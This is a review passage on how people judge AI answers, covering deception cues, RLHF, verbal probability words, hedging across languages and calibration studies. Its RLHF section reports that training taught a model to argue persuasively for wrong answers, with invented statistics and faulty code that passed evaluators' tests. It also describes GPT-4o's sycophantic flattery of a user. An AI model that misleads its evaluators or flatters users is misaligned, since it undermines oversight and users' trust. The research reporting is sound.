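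Each method failed only when the rewriting targeted it. Once a language model adds the detail that liars tend to leave out, false stories seem as detailed as true ones. Readers still judge stories by their detail, but it no longer indicates whether a story is true.

A model can have some effect without being given the rule. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, the researchers only asked GPT-4-turbo to make the fabricated stories appear truthful. Readers who judged truthfulness directly rated these stories as more truthful than the true ones, 6.34 against 5.88. But the researchers left the true stories in their writers' own words, so readers may partly have been responding to better prose. Readers also had no warning that the fabricated stories had been rewritten.

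### Training a model on people's approval

Training can also fit a model's text to readers' habits without anyone asking for it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's answers, and developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict their preferences. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher on the reward model.

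If raters prefer answers that merely look right, training on their ratings will favour those answers too. Raters also tend to approve of assertive answers, which may discourage hedging. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such training makes wrong answers harder to spot. In one task, a small model, Llama-2-7B, chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the story and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and could run tests on it.

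| Task | Evaluators' judgments that were wrong, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model trained for this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more answers after the training, but the share of correct answers barely changed. In the first row, they ended up doing worse than chance.

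Their comments help explain why. Before RLHF, the model sometimes began by defending answer A and ended by defending B, or offered evidence that made no sense. After RLHF, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its fallacies less obvious. In one case it supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with invented statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing. Its faulty programs became harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote.

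In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code of this study, which many people took as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. During training, the program cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500 each. They estimate that 86–88% of the training examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, so the language model could hardly learn to answer correctly. The reward model did not see the story at all and could only reward arguments for sounding good.

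Chandna and colleagues then repaired one of the three set-ups. They gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. When they cut the story again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluation, so it is unknown whether the model's remaining errors in the repaired set-up would be harder to spot. They also doubt that similar but milder cuts explain most of the programming result.

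Wen's team defends its claim in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique. They argue that cutting texts short is common where computing power is limited, and that real raters often have no time to check a long document. The second point is reasonable, but it does not explain why the model itself had to answer without seeing most of the story. The experiment is better evidence about training in which nobody can check the answers than about RLHF in general.

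Chandna and colleagues accept the general risk and say that training on users' feedback has misled people in real products. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a well-known failure, an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o extremely sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. When a user reported feeling like both a god and a prophet, it replied "That's incredibly powerful."

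### What a reader can still check

Contradictions are a more reliable cue than detail. If an answer contradicts itself, at least one of its statements is false, however it was written. But an answer without contradictions may still be wrong, and in Wen and colleagues' experiment the trained model contradicted itself less when arguing for wrong answers. Readers who look for contradictions may therefore catch fewer errors as models improve.

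A reader learns less from an invalid step, because it shows only that the argument fails to support its conclusion. Invalid steps also take effort to find. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate answers from several chatbots over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features and let well-written errors pass. Danry and colleagues recommend teaching people to recognise invalid arguments, but did not test whether this helps.

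Readers may do better if they also see the case against an answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed people AI answers to hard science and mathematics problems, half of them wrong. The participants had finished high school, but most could not solve the problems themselves. Those who saw only the answer accepted 61% of the right answers and 53% of the wrong ones. Those who also saw an argument for the answer accepted 75% and 58%, and those who saw arguments on both sides accepted 68% and 47%.

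That is the desired pattern, but overall accuracy rose only from 53.8% to 60.4%. Each group had just 25 people judging eight answers apiece, so the difference could easily be due to chance. People who saw the model's full reasoning also reached 60.4%, though they accepted more of both the right and the wrong answers.

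## What readers take "probably" and "possibly" to mean

Readers can use a hedge without following any argument. If an assistant writes "It's probably Nouakchott", they only need to know roughly how much doubt "probably" expresses. Psychologists have measured how people interpret such words since the 1960s.

### Turning words into numbers

Researchers usually show people a phrase and ask what probability, from 0 to 100%, they take it to mean. Some also ask for the lowest and highest values that would fit. A wide range means the phrase is vague to that reader. If readers put their ranges in different places, they disagree about what the phrase means.

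*The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022) pooled 21 studies published from 1967 to 2018, with 11 to 683 participants each. It covered the 35 expressions that at least four of the studies had tested. On average, people took "impossible" to mean a 7% chance, "perhaps" 50%, "reasonably possible" 62% and "definite" 95%. The averages are spread fairly evenly between the extremes, and the largest gap between neighbouring averages is the 12 points between "perhaps" and "reasonably possible".

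These four averages have standard errors of 2 to 4 points, which measure how far off each average may be, not how much readers differ. Individual readers differ a lot. In one experiment that Vogel and colleagues cite, readings of "likely" ran from 50% to 95%. For 29 of the 35 expressions, the averages also varied between studies by more than chance would explain, partly because the studies were so different. About half gave the words no particular context, and a third used medical contexts. Most participants across the studies were students.

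In *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, Mosteller and Youtz (1990) compared 20 studies of 52 expressions and found that the average probability people assigned to most of them varied only modestly between groups such as students, physicians and science writers. But an average over dozens of people can be fairly stable even when individuals disagree, so it doesn't show how a particular user will interpret an assistant's wording.

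The table shows how people typically read each term and how much they disagree. The figures come from a survey by Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider, as reported in *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022). The spread is presumably a standard deviation.

| Phrase | Median reading | Spread (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% | 10.9 |
| Highly likely | 90% | 8.4 |
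| Likely | 70% | 11.3 |
| Probably | 70% | 12.9 |
| About even | 50% | 4.9 |
| Unlikely | 20% | 15.0 |
| Improbable | 10% | 17.5 |

People agree most on the meaning of "about even", which is more or less a number already. They agree less on "unlikely" and "improbable" than on "likely", and other researchers have also found that people translate negative words into numbers less precisely.

Van Tiel, Sauerland and Franke (2022) point out in *Meaning and Use in the Expression of Estimative Probability* that asking people to put numbers on words makes them think about what the words mean, so they may draw distinctions that they would not make in ordinary reading. They instead studied how people choose the words. They showed 255 people pictures of vases holding 100 red and black marbles and asked them to describe, without numbers, the chance of drawing a red one. The participants gave 1,379 different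 descriptions, far more than any study of readers has covered.

### Why "possible" divides readers

Mosteller and Youtz found that the word "possible" was the one clear exception to the modest variation. Its median reading was 38.5%, and the middle half of the answers ran from about 17% to 60%. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) describes two clusters in these answers, one near zero and one near 50%.

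"Possible" has two reasonable readings. In the strict sense that many linguists use, something is possible if its probability is above zero, so "It's possible that the capital is Nouakchott" only means that the answer isn't ruled out. In everyday use, people often say "possible" when they think something has a reasonable chance. A reader can't tell from the word alone which sense an assistant means, and "possibly" presumably has the same problem.

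Ulmer and colleagues give a wider range for "possible", from 17% to 89% with an average of 42%. Their figures combine Mosteller and Youtz's results on how people read the word with van Tiel and colleagues' on how people use it. The 17% matches the lower end of the middle half of readers, and the 89% presumably comes from people using the word to describe marbles. For readers alone, 17% to 60% is a better guide, though it covers only the middle half of them.

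### Agreement on order

People agree much more on which of two phrases is stronger than on what number each one means. In a study that Vogel and colleagues cite, British, Greek and Malaysian participants ranked 23 expressions in a fairly stable order but gave them considerably different numbers. Each person also tends to interpret a phrase consistently. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, several reviews have found that one reader may regularly take "likely" to mean at least 50% and another at least 75%, although some researchers doubt that people are so consistent when the context changes.

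Mosteller and Youtz found that adding "very" or a negation to a probability word roughly halves the distance between its meaning and the nearer end of the scale. If "probable" means 70%, "very probable" means about 85%.

AUC depends only on order, so readers who assign different probabilities to the same hedges can still separate right answers from wrong ones equally well. But they may differ in which answers they check, because that depends on whether the probability they assign seems high enough.

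### How the subject changes the meaning

People take a word like "probably" to mean a higher probability when the event it describes is common. "It will probably snow" would suggest a higher chance in Oslo than in Rome. Ulmer and colleagues trace this finding to experiments from 1986. If the same habit applies to assistants, a user who believes that an assistant is nearly always right will read more confidence into its "probably" than a sceptical user will.

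The seriousness of an event can also affect how people interpret these words. Ulmer and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment in which people took "possible" to mean a higher probability for deafness than for insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. A likely reason is that people soften bad news, and listeners allow for it. Other research on health information has found a small shift in the opposite direction, so the effect may depend on the word or the setting. Where it occurs, a user who reads that a serious illness is "possible" may take the word as a tactful warning rather than an admission that the assistant doesn't know.

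When "likely" describes a quantity, people may also use it without meaning a high probability. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* reviews research in which people learned that batteries in a test had lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours. They chose 2.5 hours as a "likely" duration, even though the chance of that exact result may be far below 50%. They seem to have taken "likely" to mean "typical" or "more likely than the alternatives". So if an assistant writes that a repair will "likely" cost £300, a reader who assumes a 70% chance of that price may be wrong, even if £300 is the best guess.

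### Official scales

Organisations that publish forecasts have tried to solve these problems by giving each term a fixed meaning. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, defines "likely" as above 66%, "very likely" as above 90% and "virtually certain" as above 99%. "Unlikely" means below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%.

David Budescu and colleagues tested this scale by asking people what eight sentences from the panel's reports meant (summarised in Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019, *Verbal probabilities*). When participants could open a table of definitions through a link, their readings matched the scale 27% of the time, and they opened the table about one time in eight. When the numbers appeared in brackets beside the word, readings matched the scale 40% of the time.

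The trouble comes partly from overlapping definitions. A probability of 95% is both "likely" and "very likely" on the panel's scale, but a reader could reasonably assume that "likely" stops where "very likely" begins. The European Food Safety Authority reviewed several tests of the scale in *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*. It reports that readers also took words for high probabilities to mean lower ones than intended, and words for low probabilities to mean higher ones. Some even put the terms in the wrong order.

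American intelligence agencies use a scale that gives each probability phrase its own range, with no overlap between ranges. "Very unlikely", for example, means 5–20%. Wintle and colleagues tested the scale with 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian. Each participant read eight sentences from intelligence reports and gave a lowest, best and highest estimate of the probability the writer meant. The researchers then divided the width shared by the participant's range and the official one by the total width the two covered. A reader who took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% would share 10 points (5 to 15) out of 19 (1 to 20), an overlap of 53%.

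Readers who saw only the words had an average overlap of 32%. A link to the table, or a box that appeared when they moved the mouse over the word, made no clear difference. Numbers in brackets raised the overlap to 66%. Even then, readers did not simply adopt the range they were shown, perhaps because they had their own views on the forecasts.

Another approach starts from what people already think the words mean. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, set the boundary between two neighbouring phrases at the probability that people were equally likely to describe with either. The resulting scale worked better than the climate panel's. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, applied a similar idea to AI. They used Vogel and colleagues'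 averages to train a model to write "likely" when its confidence is between 55% and 70%, "quite likely" up to 80% and "very likely" up to 90%. But they used GPT-5 to rate how certain the answers sounded, so their test does not show whether people would notice such small differences.

### Hedges written by an AI

Most of this research used single words or sentences written by people. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) tested complete sentences from an AI model, such as "I can say with certainty that it's b." They had OpenAI's GPT-5 mini write answers to multiple-choice questions at four levels of confidence in English, French, German, Italian, Hindi, Japanese and Chinese. They selected 80 answers in each language, 560 in all.

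Native speakers set two sliders to show the lowest and highest chance of being correct that the AI seemed to give its answer. They were told to judge by the phrasing alone, even if they knew the answer. The table shows the average low and high ends of their ranges across all four levels of confidence.

| Language | Annotators kept | Lower end | Upper end | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 10 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
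| English | 10 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| German | 10 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Chinese | 8 | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| French | 10 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Japanese | 9 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| Hindi | 7 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.29 |

A typical reader therefore thought a phrase could mean any value in a range covering about a quarter of the scale. Disagreement between readers adds to this vagueness.

The researchers looked for disagreement by checking whether the ranges readers gave for each phrase formed one continuous block. The ranges did so for 89% of the phrases. This is a lenient test, because ranges of 0–30%, 25–60% and 55–90% also form one block, although the readers who gave the first and last ranges don't agree at all. The clearest splits came from phrases such as "I guess d" and "There's a chance this is correct", and from Japanese sentences with two hedges, such as one meaning "I can't assert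 it, but it may be a". Some readers may have taken an admission of ignorance to mean the answer was almost certainly wrong, while others may have reasoned that a pure guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

An exclusion rule may also make the agreement look stronger than it was. Terranova and colleagues removed annotators who set a minimum below 40% for a phrase meant to sound certain, or a maximum above 60% for one meant to sound doubtful. This excludes inattentive annotators, but also anyone who sincerely reads the words in an unusual way. It removed one of the ten Japanese annotators, two of the ten Chinese and three of the ten Hindi. It removed no one in the other four languages, so the English figures are not affected. Still, ten people is a very small sample of a language's speakers.

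The languages differed most at the extremes. Italian and Hindi speakers took the weakest hedges to express more confidence than speakers of the other five languages did, and Japanese speakers took the strongest phrases to express less. But each group read different sentences, and the researchers did not have native speakers of all seven languages check them beforehand, so GPT-5 mini may have written stronger versions of the supposedly weak hedges in Italian than in English.

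Other evidence does point to real differences between languages. *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely ?* (2022) compared expressions in five languages using icon arrays, grids in which the share of marked icons represents a probability. The French, German, Mandarin and Arabic counterparts of "likely" and "probably" expressed lower probabilities than the English words, in some cases below 50%. Even a correct dictionary translation of an assistant's hedge may therefore express a different amount of doubt.

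Terranova and colleagues also used the readers' ranges to compare ways of measuring model confidence in 23 small and medium-sized open models. On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by repeated sampling, the confidence readers would infer from the models' hedges, and finally the percentages the models stated. When models answered in their own words, hedges (calibration error 0.49) did slightly better than token probabilities (0.54), but both were poor. Averaged over all these methods, calibration was better in English than in every other language except French, where the difference could be due to chance.

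Petridis and colleagues found that 19 models ranked probability words in the same order as people do. However, *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the numbers models assign to these words often differ substantially from the numbers people assign.

### The same reader in two languages

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) tested bilinguals in both their languages, so that differences between people wouldn't be mistaken for effects of language. They paired English with French, German and Japanese, and recruited 45 people for each pair. Participants saw hard geography questions, half in each language, with only the beginning of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's…". They didn't see the answer itself, so they had only this wording to go on when they said whether they would rely on the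 answer or look it up.

Participants relied on replies with strengtheners 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. They relied on hedged replies about as often in French and German as in English, but more often in Japanese, so the same people treated a Japanese hedge as a weaker warning than an English one.

Rathi and colleagues suggest that this is because Japanese speakers hedge so often. If "I think" is the normal way to answer a question, listeners learn little from it about whether the speaker has doubts. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to include an expression of confidence in every answer, 59% of its Japanese expressions were weak, which fits this pattern. Japanese users would therefore see more hedges but get less warning from each.

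The strengtheners were also risky. GPT-4o was wrong in 11% of the English answers where it used one and 15% of the Japanese ones. Multiplying these error rates by the reliance rates gives a 7.5% chance in English, and 11.7% in Japanese, that someone would rely on a wrong answer when the model sounds certain. These are only rough estimates, because the reliance rates come from geography questions and the error rates from academic ones.

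These results don't fully agree with those of Terranova and colleagues, whose Japanese readers saw less confidence in strong phrases than speakers of other languages did. The studies used different phrases and participants, which may fully explain the discrepancy, but they also asked different questions. Terranova and colleagues asked how sure the AI seemed, while Rathi and colleagues asked what people would do. A reader may think an assistant sounds unsure and still use its answer.

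### Three readers and one "probably"

Suppose an assistant is 70% confident in an answer and writes "probably". Its confidence is well calibrated, so 70% of such answers are right. Three people read the answer:

- Ada takes "probably" to mean 45–69%.
- Ben takes it to mean 58–82%.
- Cara takes it to mean 71–95%.

These readers are invented but realistic. Each range is about as wide as those Terranova and colleagues found in English. The midpoints, 57%, 70% and 83%, vary about as much as the answers for "probably" in Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey.

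Looking up the answer takes 10 minutes, and fixing a missed mistake takes 40. If each reader acts on the middle of their range, Ada thinks the answer has a 43% chance of being wrong, so she expects to lose about 17 minutes by accepting it (0.43 × 40). Ben expects to lose 12 minutes and Cara about 7. Ada and Ben therefore check the answer, while Cara accepts it. Accepting it actually loses 12 minutes on average, so Cara should have checked.

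The next table repeats the calculation for mistakes of different sizes.

| Cost of a missed mistake | Worth checking if the chance of being right is below | Ada (57%) | Ben (70%) | Cara (83%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 50% | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| 25 minutes | 60% | checks | accepts | accepts |
| 40 minutes | 75% | checks | checks | accepts |
| 100 minutes | 90% | checks | checks | checks |

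Ben reads the word as the assistant meant it, so he makes the best choice in every row. Ada and Cara make the same choice as Ben when a mistake would be trivial or very serious. They choose wrongly only in between, where they lose little time. Ada wastes an average of 2.5 minutes in the second row, and Cara loses 2 in the third. A vague hedge can therefore be useful if the assistant uses it for the answers that warrant it.

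### How fine a scale can words support?

If readers take each phrase to cover a quarter of the probability scale, only about four phrases can fit without overlapping. They might mean "probably wrong", "could go either way", "probably right" and "almost certain". This is a rough estimate, since readers may well use narrower ranges near the ends of the scale.

Differences between readers reduce the precision further. If Mosteller and Youtz's rule for "very" applies to Ada, she will take "very probably" to mean about 79%, still less than the 83% that Cara takes plain "probably" to mean. A nine-level system like that of Eikema and colleagues may help someone who can compare the phrases in several answers side by side. A reader with a single answer can expect to learn roughly which quarter of the scale the assistant means, and often less than that from "possibly".

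## How well readers judge ordinary AI answers

Assistants often answer without hedging, so readers must judge reliability from the answer and any explanation that comes with it. Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people do this in a study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025. They showed 301 native English speakers in the United States 40 questions each, along with an AI model's answers, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right.

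The answers came from three models. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and world history, at levels from high school to professional exams. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, gave short answers to trivia questions.

The researchers measured each model's confidence from its token probabilities, then picked questions so that low-confidence and high-confidence answers were about equally common. Participants therefore saw far more wrong answers than someone asking these models trivia questions normally would. GPT-4o mini was right on 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions, but on only 63% of the 336 used in the experiments. GPT-3.5 was right on 55% of its selected questions and PaLM 2 on 50%.

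In Experiment 1, 122 of the participants read default explanations. The researchers produced these by telling the model which answer it had given and asking it to explain that answer, without saying how sure it should sound. On a question about two colliding carts, GPT-3.5 began and ended its explanation with "The answer is [A] Velocity", which was correct. Because this kind of prompt asks for a justification, it may produce less hedging than a user would see after an open question.

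### The discrimination gap and the calibration gap

The table compares the model's own confidence with the confidence of people who read its default explanations.

| Model | AUC, model confidence | AUC, readers | ECE, model confidence | ECE, readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.104 | 0.264 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.154 | 0.291 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.781 | 0.592 | 0.141 | 0.165 |

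The model's confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about three times in four, and readers' ratings were higher for the right answer about three times in five. These proportions are AUCs, and Steyvers and colleagues call the difference between them the discrimination gap. The calibration gap is the corresponding difference in expected calibration error (ECE), which measures how far confidence is from actual accuracy. On the multiple-choice questions, this gap arose mainly because readers trusted the answers too much.

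The calibration gap was small on the trivia questions, partly because GPT-4o mini's own confidence was too low. Readers of its answers were still no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones than readers of the other two models' answers.

The models in this study are old, but their confidence was about as informative as that of newer models. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published results on factual questions and finds that most AUCs for model confidence are between 0.70 and 0.85.

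People judging whether a speaker is lying have an AUC of about 0.56, and readers of AI answers seem to do about as badly or slightly better. The comparison is rough, since the figure for lies comes from yes-or-no judgments and an assumption about bell curves, whereas these readers gave graded ratings. The readers could also see the question, and may sometimes have known the answer or realised that the question was hard, while judges of lies had little besides the statement itself. The readers' score also depends on which questions were chosen, and would have been much higher on a set where the model's errors were absurd.

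Self-rated knowledge of the subject seems to have helped participants little. Among those who read GPT-3.5's answers, participants who rated their expertise in a topic above 50% had an AUC of 0.600, compared with 0.579 for the others, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Nine ways to word the same answer

Experiment 2 had 179 new participants and varied both how sure the model sounded and how much it wrote. Each answer came with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The answer and phrase appeared alone (about 9 words), with a short explanation (typically 24 to 34 words) or with a long one (64 to 115). Across participants, each question appeared about equally often in all nine versions, so the wording was unrelated to whether the answer was right.

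With all three models, readers' confidence was lowest after "not sure", higher after "somewhat sure" and highest after "sure". The evidence for each increase was very strong, with the data more than 100 times as likely if the difference was real as if it wasn't. Readers agreed moderately about how much each version should affect their confidence. The average correlation between pairs of readers was 0.55 for two of the models and 0.34 for the other.

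The longer doubtful versions also contained objections, because the prompt told the model to explain why it was not sure. In one short explanation of the cart question, the model began by doubting A, the correct answer, and ended by declaring that the answer was D. Some of the drop in confidence may come from arguments like this rather than from the hedge.

Readers were more confident after long explanations than after short ones, and least confident after the phrase alone. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the phrase alone, and the data were about four times as likely if length makes no difference to this ability as if it does.

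Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people read the explanations superficially and take length as a sign of quality. Researchers have also found this length bias in other settings, such as peer reviews of scientific papers. Something similar may happen when people compare whole answers. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), participants saw pairs of answers from a system that looks up documents before it writes. Many preferred the objectively worse answer when it was clearer, more detailed or easier to act on.

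The second experiment also hints at where the readers' modest success in the first one came from. Readers had an AUC of 0.57 after the bare phrase even when the hedges were unrelated to correctness, so they must have learned something from the question and answer themselves. With default explanations, the AUC was only about 0.60. The wording of those explanations may have added even less than this difference suggests, because irrelevant hedges move ratings up and down at random, which would have lowered the 0.57 figure.

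### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Steyvers and colleagues then asked what would happen if the wording did depend on the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, their rule gives an answer the wording "I am not sure" if the model's confidence is 0.65 or less, "I am somewhat sure" if it is between 0.65 and 0.75, and "I am sure" if it is higher.

The researchers simulated this rule by keeping only the ratings from Experiment 2 in which the wording matched the model's confidence, so no participant used an assistant that followed it. If GPT-3.5's confidence in an answer was 0.46, they kept only the ratings from people who had seen it with "I am not sure". Since each question appeared equally often at all three levels, about a third of the ratings remained. The announcement by UC Irvine (2025) gives the impression that the wording in the experiment itself was linked to the model's confidence,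 but this is true only of the selected ratings.

| Model | "Not sure" up to | "Sure" above | Readers' AUC, default → matched | Readers' ECE, default → matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.589 → 0.694 | 0.264 → 0.150 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.602 → 0.652 | 0.291 → 0.225 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.592 → 0.689 | 0.165 → 0.111 |

Matched wording closed about a third of the discrimination gap for PaLM 2 and two thirds for GPT-3.5. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the thresholds that gave the best results on the same ratings. Averaged over every pair of thresholds they tried, the AUC for readers of GPT-3.5 was 0.649, still clearly better than with default explanations. Matched wording also helped in a further experiment with 81 people, in which GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 rewrote their default explanations to sound either more or less sure.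 Choosing thresholds in the same way gave AUCs of 0.678 and 0.689.

The simulation could also understate the benefit. Participants saw hedges on right and wrong answers alike, so they could not learn that a hedge meant anything. People who used an assistant with targeted hedges for weeks might come to rely on them more, or might get used to them and stop noticing. Only live tests of targeted hedges can show which would happen.

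The table shows how many errors a reader would catch at these AUCs. In this example, an assistant gives 100 answers and gets 15 wrong, the same error rate as GPT-4o mini on the full set of trivia questions. The reader checks the answers that seem most doubtful, which include 30% of the right ones, or about 26. The estimates assume the same bell curves as the calculation for lies. They also assume that the AUCs for GPT-4o mini's selected questions would hold for an ordinary mix.

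| What the reader goes by | AUC | Wrong answers caught (of 15) | Share of checks that find an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (checks at random) | 0.50 | 4.5 | 15% |
| Default explanations | 0.592 | 6.3 | 20% |
| Wording matched to model confidence | 0.689 | 8.5 | 25% |
| Model confidence itself | 0.781 | 10.8 | 30% |

Using default explanations to decide which answers to check is barely better than checking at random. Wording matched to the model's confidence would help the reader catch two more errors with almost the same effort, but three in four checks would still be unnecessary. Even a reader who could see the model's confidence directly would miss four errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* describes a similar limit for assistants that withhold doubtful answers. With an AUC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% would also mean withholding 52% of the correct answers.

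### Doubt without a better answer

After rating each multiple-choice answer, participants chose an answer of their own. They agreed with the AI 82% of the time and were about as accurate as the model whose answers they had read. Their accuracy was 51% with GPT-3.5, which scored 52%, and 45% with PaLM 2, which scored 47%.

Participants had some basis for overruling the AI, which was right on only 39% of the questions where they did so, well below its average. But the answers they chose instead were right even less often, 33% of the time.

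Wording matched to the model's confidence did not make participants' own answers more accurate, because overruling the AI helps only if the reader's alternative is more likely to be right. Steyvers and colleagues cite earlier research in which people without specialist knowledge got 35% of similar questions right, compared with 25% for guessing. An answer that the model marks "not sure" may well have a 40% or 50% chance of being right, so a reader without specialist knowledge would usually do better to accept it.

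Participants in the experiment had no good way to act on their doubts. They were supposed to answer the multiple-choice questions using only the AI's response and their own knowledge, and the researchers told them not to look up the trivia answers. A user at home can search the web, ask someone who knows or put off a decision, so the result does not show that warnings are useless in general.

### Newer experiments with explanations

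Current assistants would get many more of these questions right than GPT-3.5 did, and they write better. Their remaining errors will tend to be on harder questions, where a lay reader has even less knowledge to judge the answer by. No newer experiment repeats the comparison between readers and model confidence, but several have tested whether explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones, with similar results.

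In the experiment by Palod and colleagues on hard science and mathematics problems, one group saw each answer with a summary of the model's reasoning, which is what the big AI companies usually show. This group judged 56.2% of the answers correctly, accepting 65% of the right answers and 52% of the wrong ones. People who saw only the answers judged 53.8% correctly. The groups were small, so this difference could easily be due to chance. Half the answers were wrong and each judgment was yes or no, so 56.2% accuracy is equivalent to an AUC of 0.56.

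*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) looked at cases where a person's first answer differed from the AI's. People switched to the AI's answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong, an AUC of 0.57. Written explanations were most persuasive to people with no experience of AI. These participants switched to 77% of the right answers and 73% of the wrong ones, so they could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones.

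People in both experiments might have had little idea of the answer. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) instead gave 320 people a table of relevant facts about a student or a worker, such as study time or education. Participants decided whether the student had passed a course or the worker earned more than a certain amount. They also saw a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right between two thirds and three quarters of the time. Some saw only the prediction, while others also got an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

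Explanations made people follow the prediction more often, whether it was right or wrong, and had no detectable effect on the accuracy of their decisions. Participants learned after each decision whether they had been right, which gave them some chance to discover how far they could trust the explanations, though twenty decisions may be too few. A further analysis suggested that the more persuasive explanations slowed people down and made them worse at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones, but it was unplanned, so it needs repeating.

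### Giving up "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether AI advice changes how often people decline to answer a question. In five experiments, 3,132 participants saw the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They could always leave a question unanswered. Some could also get advice from Step 3.5 Flash, a model the researchers chose knowing that it got nearly all of these questions wrong.

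The first experiment used the live model, and the others used three saved replies from it per question. Nearly all the saved replies were plain statements. One gave the car that Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway* as "an Alfa Romeo Giulia Quadrifoglio", but it is a Toyota Aygo.

The table shows the share of questions that people left unanswered. In three of the experiments, some participants also gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

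| Experiment | No money at stake: without AI | With AI | Money at stake: without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (live model) | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b (saved replies) | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 (people also rated their confidence) | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 (reminder of the payments at each question) | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 (advice appeared automatically) | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

With AI advice available, people almost stopped saying "I don't know". In Experiment 2, their average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 when no money was at stake. But across the last three experiments, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2%. Many participants must have abandoned correct answers they would have given on their own.

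Participants seem to have copied most of what they read. Two of the 18 saved replies contained answers that the researchers' marking scheme accepts (a green turtle and a white football shirt), so someone who always copied the advice would score up to 11%, close to what participants scored.

Payments made people more careful. In Experiment 2, they asked for advice on an average of 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and were right 17% of the time instead of 10%. But people who could consult the AI still lost an average of about 38 cents over the six questions, while people who couldn't lost about 7 cents.

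Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants didn't know that. Someone whose usual assistant is mostly right has good reason to accept what it writes, and no reason to hold back a guess when wrong answers aren't penalized. Even with equal rewards and penalties, answering is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, and participants with access to AI put theirs at about 74%. They acted reasonably given what they believed, but they misjudged the answers, finding them convincing when they were usually wrong.

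The experiments do not show whether people would stop saying "I don't know" so completely if the advice were usually right, as it normally is with current assistants. In that case, following the advice instead of saying "I don't know" would often be an improvement. The researchers also did not test hedged advice, so the results show how people respond to wrong answers stated plainly, but not whether a hedge would have kept people from accepting them.

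### A warm tone and the decision to check

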